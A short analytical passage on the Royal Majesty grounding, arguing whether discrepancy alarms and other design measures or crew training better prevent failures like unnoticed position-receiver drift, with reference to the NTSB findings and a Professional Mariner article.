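The Royal Majesty's officers expected the ship's two position receivers to agree to within a mile near Bermuda. An alarm that sounded whenever the receivers differed by more than two miles would not have required the officers to remember anything. Even if the receivers had initially differed by a mile in the direction opposite to the drift, the ship's average drift would have triggered the alarm after about six hours, more than a day before the grounding.

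Supporters of training can answer that design depends on people too. The Ovit's officers knew that their alarm made no sound but did not report it. A second alarm would not help a crew that tolerated a broken one. Engineers also cannot build an alarm for a fault that nobody has foreseen. New equipment takes years to reach existing ships and plants, whereas an operator could practise handling a failed position signal next month.

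Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* accuses the NTSB of concentrating on automation and virtually ignoring the basics of watchkeeping. That is unfair, since the NTSB explicitly criticised the officers for not confirming buoys and lights. But the article is right that the second officer didn't need to learn more about satellite receivers to know that he had not seen a buoy. He needed to follow a rule he already knew, so a course that merely repeated it might have changed little.

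If a fault can be specified in advance, it is usually better to first design the equipment to reveal it or prevent the wrong action, because this also protects people who are untrained, tired or distracted. Training is more useful for the remaining work, especially finding out why a system is not doing what the crew expects. Standardising controls across a fleet would help with both, because sailors could use what they practised on one ship when they move to the next.
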